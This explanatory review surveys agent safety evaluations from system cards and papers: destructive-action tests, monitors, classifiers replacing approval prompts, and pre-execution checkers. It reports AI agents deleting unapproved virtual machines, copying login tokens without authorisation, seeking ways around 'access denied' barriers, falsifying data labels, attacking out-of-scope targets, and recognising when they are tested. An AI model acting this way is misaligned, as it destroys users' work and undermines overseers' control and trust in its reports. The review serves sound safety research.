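OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four models on a test of whether they preserve a user's changes and avoid accidental destruction. It adds a harder test, in which an agent must undo its own work after a long run in a workspace that also contains the user's work. "Perfect reversion" appears to mean that the agent undid exactly its own changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses different measures for a model family with three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna. It reports how often the model avoids overwriting changes and data that the testers planted, and how often it does so and also completes the task. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

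| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved | Avoidance only | Avoidance and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | – | 0.81 | 0.37 |
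| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | – | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The failure rate on the first test fell from 24% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 12% for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the training may not have caused the drop. According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI evaluated and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, so the older scores reflect the combined effect of training and instructions. The table also doesn't include an otherwise identical model without the training.

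GPT-5.3-Codex avoided destructive actions in 88% of the first tests but preserved the user's work in only 8% of the clean-up tests, so a good score on one test can be a poor guide to performance on a closely related one. OpenAI then trained its agents on that kind of clean-up, again with simulated user work to protect. GPT-5.5 undid its own changes perfectly about half the time, compared with 18% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of the tests. OpenAI chose long and difficult runs for these tests, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower.

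OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting data without the extra cautious instructions, because it also wanted them to work more independently. Sol's avoidance score is 0.83, which OpenAI describes as slightly below GPT-5.5's. Sol failed in 17% of runs, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The combined score also measures whether the agent completed the task, since an agent that does nothing overwrites nothing. Both models have a combined score of 0.44, because Sol completed the task in 53% of the runs in which it overwrote nothing, compared with half for GPT-5.5, and this offset its lower avoidance score. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests, so chance may explain part of the difference between the models.

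OpenAI trains these models, writes the tests, chooses the measures and scores the results. This makes progress hard for outsiders to check, especially when the measures change, though it doesn't make the scores wrong. GPT-5.5 is the only model in the table with scores on both sets of measures.

### Going further than the user intended

Agents can also cause damage in ways other than overwriting a user's edits. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

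The comparison uses records of internal coding jobs at OpenAI. OpenAI cut each record off partway through and had both models produce the next turn, while another model simulated the responses of outside tools. A language-model monitor then graded the severity of the behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour "that a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, switching off a monitoring system or uploading passwords to an unapproved service. Severity 4 means behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not seen Sol behave this way.

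In a later comparison, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor flagged Sol 73 times at severity 3 or above over 54,218 tasks, or about once in 740 tasks. A company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day could expect about 13 of these actions daily. OpenAI had earlier reported a severity-3 rate of 0.01% for GPT-5.5, but the rate did not necessarily rise 13-fold, because the company has since changed the severity scale and increased the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11.

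The count also depends on what the monitor recognises. The GPT-5.5 card describes a check on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled severity 3, which the monitor flagged correctly 97.6% of the time. The researchers then removed the description of a category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and had it regrade cases from that category. It then rated fewer than half of the severity-3 cases a 3, although it rated 95% of them at least a 2. Kinds of harm missing from the instructions could therefore be more common than the flags suggest.

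In one case that OpenAI describes, a user gave Sol permission to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3, which were simulated computers running on a shared server. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped when the user objected. In another case, a job couldn't read its files in the cloud, so Sol searched for stored login tokens and copied them to another machine to get the job running again. The user had not authorised this.

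OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the model being eager to finish and treating anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden as allowed. It suspects that part of the increase comes from Sol being more persistent than GPT-5.5 at the highest reasoning settings, and it has seen stronger effects when the instructions tell the model to keep going. Persistence is useful when a program fails to compile, but when a machine name is missing, it can lead the agent to delete something else. OpenAI advises users to supervise the model's work, particularly on long jobs.

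### GPT-6 Astra in workplace tests

OpenAI reports a wider set of tests for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The tests use realistic messaging, email, browsing, project management and sales applications. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions on when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

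| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Disruption of a service | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

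Astra's rate of destructive actions in these tests rounded to 0.0%. If there were 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. Astra also did better in the simulated coding jobs, with 34 flags at severity 3 or above compared with Sol's 73. If the flags are independent, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol.

OpenAI built some tests only after Astra had finished training, so the model could not have been trained on them. In one, the agent runs into a barrier such as an "access denied" message, and it fails the test if it looks for a way around the barrier. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed 64% of the time and Astra 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes.

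Long jobs remain a weakness. OpenAI also tested dots, a product in which Astra works continuously on a user's behalf, by giving it a series of related tasks in one workspace. The agent's permissions often changed between tasks, and it had to work out the new limits from business records and earlier decisions. It exceeded its authority in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI rated these violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, as moderate and found no severe breaches. On a server, an agent could similarly mistake permission to empty one folder for permission to empty the next.

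### Wrong predictions and wrong priorities

In July 2026, users of OpenAI's coding agent reported file deletions. OpenAI's explanation involved $HOME, the variable that stores the location of a user's personal folder.

A variable like this can cause a loss in a few ordinary steps. Suppose an agent wants to test a program without touching the user's settings. It points $HOME at an empty temporary folder, runs the test and then deletes whatever folder $HOME refers to. If it runs the delete command in a new session, $HOME may have reverted to its original value, in which case the command deletes the user's documents. The agent never meant to delete anything of value, but it wrongly predicted what its command would do.

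Permissions can limit the damage from such a mistake. In its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI describes a default sandbox for Mac and Linux computers that lets the agent change files only in the current project. The faulty command might still delete the project, but it would leave the rest of the home folder intact. Users can also approve commands that run outside the sandbox with full access, in which case the sandbox wouldn't prevent the deletion. The sandbox works like a simple shield, because it doesn't have to predict what a command will do or identify which files matter.

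Like a plan evaluator, an agent can also predict a harm correctly but give it too little weight. Telling the agent the outcome before it acts can distinguish this failure from a misprediction. If the agent cancels a command after learning that it will delete the user's documents, it had only mispredicted the outcome. If it runs the command anyway, a more accurate world model would not have prevented the deletion.

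The login token incident is a fairly clear case of wrong priorities, since Sol searched for the tokens, copied them and got the intended result. The virtual machine incident is harder to classify because Sol may have wrongly concluded that machines 5, 6 and 7 were the ones the user meant. But Sol had identified the names as different and could have asked the user. Git also normally refuses to remove a working copy with uncommitted changes, and forcing the removal overrides that safeguard.

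Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, ran a test that comes close to informing the agent in advance. OpenAI reports that Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing, compared with about 34 cases expected at the original rate. Knowing the consequences evidently reduced falsification, though the explanation may also have made it more obvious what the testers were looking for.

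The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been switched on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise, for example by contributing malicious code to them. In a subset of runs that were more likely to produce such attacks, Astra always considered in its reasoning what was in scope, and it often went ahead regardless. All the targets were simulated, and Astra sometimes noticed this, so the institute could not tell whether it would attack real ones.

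An agent can guard against the $HOME mistake by printing the folder's name before deleting it, and more capable models should make fewer such mistakes. But a more capable agent with the wrong priorities may also find more ways around an obstacle. Training with the simulated user mainly changes the agent's priorities. A model that overwrites a line has usually predicted that its edit will do so, and the reward trains it to treat the line as important.

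### Training on written rules

Developers can also train a model on the rules themselves. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, the model first receives written rules with a task and produces reasoning that applies them. Developers keep the good examples and train the model to reason the same way without being given the rules. They then use reinforcement learning with a grader that has access to the rules, so the reward depends on whether the model applied them. The model also learns reasons that it can use in other cases.

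OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of this method in September 2025. The rules required the model to report conflicts between its instructions openly and to take no covert actions, meaning it must not deliberately hide or distort information that matters for its task. The researchers trained versions of two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and compared them with the originals on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks.

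| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

For o3, that is about a 30-fold reduction. Some of the remaining failures were serious, and 0.4% is still 4 failures in every 1,000 runs of tests designed to provoke them.

The researchers couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that somebody might be evaluating them. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased the amount of this reasoning and more common when they reduced it.

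Newer models still show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Apollo found that at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against Astra being well aligned. In its simulated coding jobs, OpenAI found signs that the model recognised the test in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

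OpenAI points out in the GPT-5.6 card that a model may also take risks because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. Training against a simulated user could encourage this. If simulated edits look different from real ones, a model could learn to protect simulated edits without learning much about protecting real ones, or it could mistake a real server for another exercise.

### Rules and examples in new situations

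A written rule can cover harms that no training example contains, which in principle gives rules an advantage in preventing catastrophes. The confirmation policy offers some evidence, since OpenAI tested the same models with and without it. For Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths, and it can require approval for purchases. Destructive actions fell from 2.9% to 0.0%, but data leaks fell by less than two-fifths, and service disruptions didn't fall at all. Unauthorised messages to outsiders fell only from 12.9% to 8.4%, although the policy also covers certain messages. OpenAI had also trained the models to follow such policies, so the comparison doesn't show what a written rule would do on its own.

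The AI Security Institute found a larger effect from a more specific rule. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. This is strong evidence for stating a limit the designer has thought of, but it also means Astra had not reliably inferred the limit.

The effects of rewards and penalties can also carry over to new tasks. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target, which they were not supposed to attack, in the surrounding test system. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on this target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, but OpenAI says it did not build training tasks of this kind to target the test. However,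 OpenAI had also trained Astra on many examples of how its written principles apply in practice, so the result doesn't show whether the penalties or the principles made the difference.

The deliberative alignment study doesn't settle the question either. Its tests presented new situations, but the harm was still deception, which the rules described. To test generalisation to an untrained kind of harm, researchers could use reward alone to train one copy of a model to preserve a simulated user's edits, and train a second copy on the same tasks with a written rule about other people's work. Both copies would then have to clean up virtual machines, backups and databases that appeared nowhere in the training. If the second copy destroyed less while finishing as many jobs, and neither showed signs of recognising the test, the difference could be attributed to the rule. Until somebody runs such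 a comparison, it is reasonable to expect rules to help most with harms that a designer can name, and unsafe to assume that either method prevents other harms.

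## Tests and field records of models that check actions before they run

Training makes destructive actions rarer but does not eliminate them, so some developers also have a model check each action before it runs. The checker has to predict what the action will do, recognise harm and have the relevant facts. Several benchmarks test these abilities in simulated tasks. Anthropic has published error rates for the checker in its coding agent, Claude Code, and a comparison of that checker with human reviewers.

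### Recognising the better of two attempts

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two records of an agent's work. Each record, or trajectory, contains the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the tools' results. The 1,171 pairs cover harmful requests, tasks where the tools are irrelevant or unavailable, complex planning and recovery from errors.

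To build the pairs, Wang and colleagues had several models attempt the same tasks with the same tools, which produced both good solutions and natural mistakes. These attempts make up 70% of the trajectories. Another 8% contain errors inserted by rule, such as ignoring one of the user's conditions or repeating a failed call unchanged. The remaining 22% are mostly good trajectories in which a model edited the agent's text to introduce a single flaw, without changing the tool calls or results.

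Three models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5. Each pair consisted of a preferred trajectory with a high median score and a lower-scoring distractor. Wang and colleagues controlled for length and formatting so that an evaluator couldn't succeed by always choosing the longer answer. They also dropped any pair if a separate comparison reversed its order. Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs and agreed far more often than chance would predict. They agreed most on refusals and least on complex planning.

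Wang and colleagues tested 21 evaluators, including reward models that score one trajectory at a time and language models that compare two trajectories. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Task family | Pairs | Qwen-Plus | GPT-5 | Best of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 51 | 55.9% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Irrelevant or unavailable tools | 275 | 63.7% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
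| Planning, one turn, easy | 144 | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.6% |
| Planning, one turn, hard | 158 | 74.7% | 62.2% | 74.8% |
| Planning, several turns, easy | 109 | 68.4% | 64.0% | 75.0% |
| Planning, several turns, hard | 73 | 68.8% | 45.8% | 68.8% |
| Recovery from errors | 361 | 73.8% | 69.4% | 75.4% |

Qwen-Plus had the highest average, at 70.0%. GPT-5 was the best at judging refusals but did slightly worse than chance on hard multi-turn plans.

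Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs of up to 4,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) but fell sharply above 32,000 tokens, where several evaluators did worse than chance. It fell more steeply for the language models than for the reward models, probably because the language models had to read both trajectories at once. The average trajectory is under 7,000 tokens in every family, so the longest group probably contains few pairs.

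The evaluators were shown the result of every tool call, so this benchmark tests whether they can recognise mistakes without having to predict what an action will do. It also covers much more than harm. Over half of the planning distractors fail mainly because of redundant calls, and an evaluator that misses those might still recognise the loss of a database. More worryingly, some evaluators rewarded an agent for completing its original plan after the user had changed the request, and some missed an unsafe final step that followed a series of harmless ones. Many of the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

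### Predicting indirect effects

A database migration can do what the user asked and also remove a rule that other programs depend on. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment on predicting indirect harm. The experiment uses seven simulated systems, each with 10 or 20 variables that influence one another from step to step. An action sets one or two variables and is unsafe if a different variable further down the causal chain crosses a threshold within three steps.

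The planner is the same for every forward model, a small world model that predicts the next states. The planner simulates six candidate actions, discards those it predicts will be unsafe and picks the most useful of the rest. If none are left, it defers instead of acting. In a quarter of the episodes no candidate is safe, so deferring is the right choice.

One of the four forward models is causal and learns a separate rule for each variable, along with which other variables influence it. The other three (a simple neural network, a recurrent network and a small transformer) predict the whole next state together. Madapathi scores each planner's unsafe choices on a scale where 0 matches a planner that simulates the true system and 1 matches a planner that expects its action to change nothing.

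| Forward model | 10 variables, action sets one | 10 variables, action sets two | 20 variables, action sets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, using the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Causal, using variables it invents | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Simple network | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Recurrent network | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Transformer | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

Causal structure helped most in larger systems and with actions that set two variables, which never occurred in training. It hurt performance when the model had to learn its own variables, because setting one of them did not amount to setting the intended variable in the system. Part of the other models' disadvantage came from errors about which variables an action sets. When Madapathi built in that information, the best scores among those models improved to 0.31, 0.28 and 0.53. In the easiest setting, the causal model's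 remaining lead could be due to chance.

Direct effects were much easier to predict. In a simpler task, the action could set the dangerous variable itself. When values fell within the training range, the simple and recurrent networks made no unsafe choices and always deferred when they should have. The transformer made an unsafe choice 2% of the time and deferred in 90% of the cases that required it. Outside that range, its rate of unsafe choices rose to about 16%. An earlier version of the paper used this task to claim that the causal model was 36 times safer than the transformer. Madapathi withdrew the claim after finding that the causal model had learned no causal links.

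The planner applies an exact definition of harm, so the main experiment tests how well it predicts outcomes but not how well it recognizes harm. Even with the best causal model, it made an unsafe choice in 8% to 21% of episodes, depending on the system, compared with 4% to 16% when it simulated the true system. It defers only when it predicts that every action is unsafe, however uncertain its predictions are. The experiment involves no language models, and its artificial systems suit the causal model unusually well.

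In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) compare a language model's prediction of its action's result with that of a small network trained on real transitions, and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt. If the predictions differ too much, the language model revises its action or its prediction. This raised task success from 66.8% to 83.8%. However, most of the runs used a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini, including how well it corrects itself, so part of the improvement depends on how accurate that imitation is.

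### Looking for evidence against an action

A language-model agent can also look up facts before it acts. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and finds the guest list on the invitation, but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. An agent that looks only for evidence supporting its action can miss such an error.

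Their method, BLACKSWAN, pauses the agent whenever it proposes an action that would change something.

1. The model predicts what the action should achieve. For the dinner, that might be a payment request to everyone who attended.
2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, each tied to a part of the proposed code. Perhaps the guest list includes someone who didn't come.
3. It tests each suspicion by reading data without changing anything, for example by searching the messages for cancellations. If the data confirm a suspicion, the agent drafts a different action, which goes through the same process.

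The model must finish its list of doubts before it starts checking them, because otherwise it tends to list only doubts that seem easy to resolve. In an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method, the model succeeded on 81.6% of tasks when it wrote the list first and then looked for errors. It succeeded on 76.0% when it wrote the list but looked for supporting evidence. Without a written list, it succeeded on about 73% whether it looked for errors or for supporting evidence.

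Oh and colleagues tested agents on AppWorld, a set of simulated applications in which an agent handles tasks such as payments and messages for a fictional user. On its 417 harder tasks, an agent without checks succeeded on 58.4%. ACCORD, a method that looks for evidence in favour of an action, reached 63.5% in Oh and colleagues' reimplementation and 69.8% in its original paper. BLACKSWAN reached 84.7%. With the language model's extended reasoning switched off, the agent without checks succeeded on 48.0% of tasks and BLACKSWAN on 81.5%.

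These figures measure task success, which requires more than avoiding harm. AppWorld counts a task as a success only if the result passes every test, so a model fails if it omits a required change or makes an unwanted one. Per 100 tasks, BLACKSWAN omitted 16.1 required changes, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. Unwanted changes are the category closest to harm, and BLACKSWAN made 26% fewer of them than ACCORD, but this count doesn't distinguish trivial changes from serious ones.

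Knowledge of context explains much of the improvement. ACCORD never checked the application that contained the error in 53.1% of its failures, compared with 11.3% of BLACKSWAN's. BLACKSWAN's more thorough checks rejected 54.4% of the actions they covered. With three of the four language models, they also made the agent cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much to run as it did without checks.

BLACKSWAN also lets an action proceed if it can neither confirm nor rule out a suspected problem. That makes sense when the suspected problem is a temporary network failure, since the agent can try again. It would be dangerous if the agent were about to delete a database and couldn't find out whether the backup worked.

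### A classifier in place of approval prompts

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each command or file change, and they approved 93% of these requests. Auto mode, introduced in March 2026 and described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode unless someone changed the setting, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

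Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project without a classifier check, because users can review those edits in Git. Most other tool calls go to the classifier, including shell commands and changes outside the project. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and is meant to block when in doubt. If its answer is to block, a second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user.

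Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees and on 52 "overeager" actions, where the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted.

| Version | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

About 40 wrong blocks in 10,000 calls give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives an interval of about 9% to 30%. That interval also doesn't account for overeager actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later.

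If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 calls the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones, let two through and wrongly block 40 harmless ones. Allowing for the uncertainty, it would let through between one and three dangerous calls. A wrong block usually means the agent has to try again, but a wrong approval may cause permanent damage.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. Better prediction of the command's effects wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the classifier also has to determine what the user's permission covers. This involves a difficult trade-off, since the second stage's reasoning cleared most of the false alarms but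 also let through about one in ten of the dangerous actions.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. An explanation could lead it to approve a dangerous action. Without the output, however, it can't check whether the agent found the name of a job in a list or made it up, and a missing fact like this can make a correct decision impossible. Still, more context doesn't always help. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the tool output, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

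### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. For each tester, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for, and approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command. The classifier judged the same commands.

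The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, so readers can calculate how often both or neither did.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the classifier or a tester could have stopped a command, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, so they were a poor backup for it.

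Both judged the same commands, so differences between the commands can't explain the gap, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance. The experiment is strong evidence that people reviewing this way miss most dangerous commands. It is weaker evidence about people protecting their own work, because the testers had no files of their own at risk and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm.

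Repetition seems to make people less careful. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic reports that in real use, people reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve. This suggests that they pay more attention to occasional, larger decisions, but it doesn't show that they detect dangerous plans, since they may reject a plan because they want something else.

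The commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment mainly tests whether the testers and the classifier can recognize obvious danger. It doesn't show how they would compare when the danger depends on something the prompt doesn't contain. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands each of them blocked, so the 89% can't be compared with a false-alarm rate from the same sessions. For high-stakes changes to live systems, the company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

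### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions its safety system had flagged, on a scale from 0 to 10, and to assess how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A grade of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested.

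In the experiment, the testers and the classifier received the same commands. Here, users chose between manual approval and auto mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. People might keep manual approval for risky work on live servers and use auto mode for routine programming. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both methods were equally good. Users could also do the opposite, which would make auto mode look worse.

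The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode has the higher overall rate of serious harm. If there were 10,000 sessions in each mode and the safety system flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. If it flagged 100 in each mode, the figures would be about six and two. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions there were in each mode or how many the system flagged.

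These records cover actual harm in real projects, which the experiment could not measure. They are consistent with auto mode preventing damage, but they don't show that switching to it caused the lower rate. The company that published both results also sells Claude Code, chose what to measure and used a model to grade the sessions, so independent tests are particularly useful.

### Independent tests and missing facts

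Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April 2026 with 128 requests for server administration. Each request had a clear goal but left open which items it covered, how far the agent could go or how risky the action was. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 160 went to the classifier, which missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The other 93 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. With those included, auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions.

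Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the deliberately ambiguous requests. This is plausible, since Anthropic had also found that the classifier often misjudged what a user had agreed to. Ji and colleagues' results show what can happen when a request is unclear, but not how often users make such requests.

Even when a request is clear, the effect of the resulting command can depend on facts that the command's text doesn't include, such as where $HOME pointed in the July 2026 deletions or whether a Git project has uncommitted edits. Anthropic has since given the classifier the project's current Git status before commands that could discard such edits.

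Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a checker that judges a command by its actual effects. Their system, CAPER, runs the command in an isolated copy of the project without network access and reports which files it changed and which connections it attempted. A language model then decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. In one example, a user asked for a database migration, but the migration program would also drop three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. CAPER blocked it because the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

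For the main test, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a program that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless program. They compared different versions of the checker with the same agent.

| Checker and information | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
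| Main model, conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Main model, conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Main model, conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Weaker model, conversation | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker model, conversation and observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

The checker prevented at least as much harm with predicted effects as with observed ones, but with predictions it remained too uncertain to allow the safe twins. Seeing the actual effects almost eliminated these false alarms. It did not make the weaker model better at preventing harm, which suggests that this model still had trouble recognising when an observed change was unacceptable. Each version ran each task only once, so a difference of four harmful outcomes, like the one between the main model's results with predicted and observed effects, could easily be due to chance.

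On the same tasks, auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous versions and blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. When Wu and colleagues replaced its classifier with CAPER inside Claude Code, these rates fell to 6.9% and 2.0%. Both checkers used GPT-5.6 Luna, so the comparison isolates the differences in their procedures and information. The comparison does not measure how accurate auto mode is with Anthropic's own classifier model.

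On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, the agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks when its actions ran without approval, 14.8% in auto mode and 10.0% with CAPER inside Claude Code. Wu and colleagues were testing their own system, but their comparison with auto mode used the same agent and checker model.

The safe twins provide the closest independent measure of how often auto mode blocks harmless actions. It blocked four of 102, a rate with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 10%. But the tasks were artificial, the classifier was another company's model, and the count covers whole tasks instead of individual calls. Neither independent study sampled ordinary work, so the 0.4% rate for such work comes only from Anthropic's own count.

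Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 calls has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Someone would have to review the blocked actions to know how many were dangerous.

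Running a command before deciding also works only when the system can undo its effects. Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with YoloFS, which shows the agent what a command has changed and lets the agent decide whether to undo it. On SABER, YoloFS led to slightly more harm than no approval at all, 21.2% against 19.7%, and they point out that nobody can take back a credential once the agent has sent it. CAPER prevents such leaks during the trial run by blocking network access. So if a command would delete a database on another company's servers, the trial shows only an attempted connection, and the checker has to predict the deletion.
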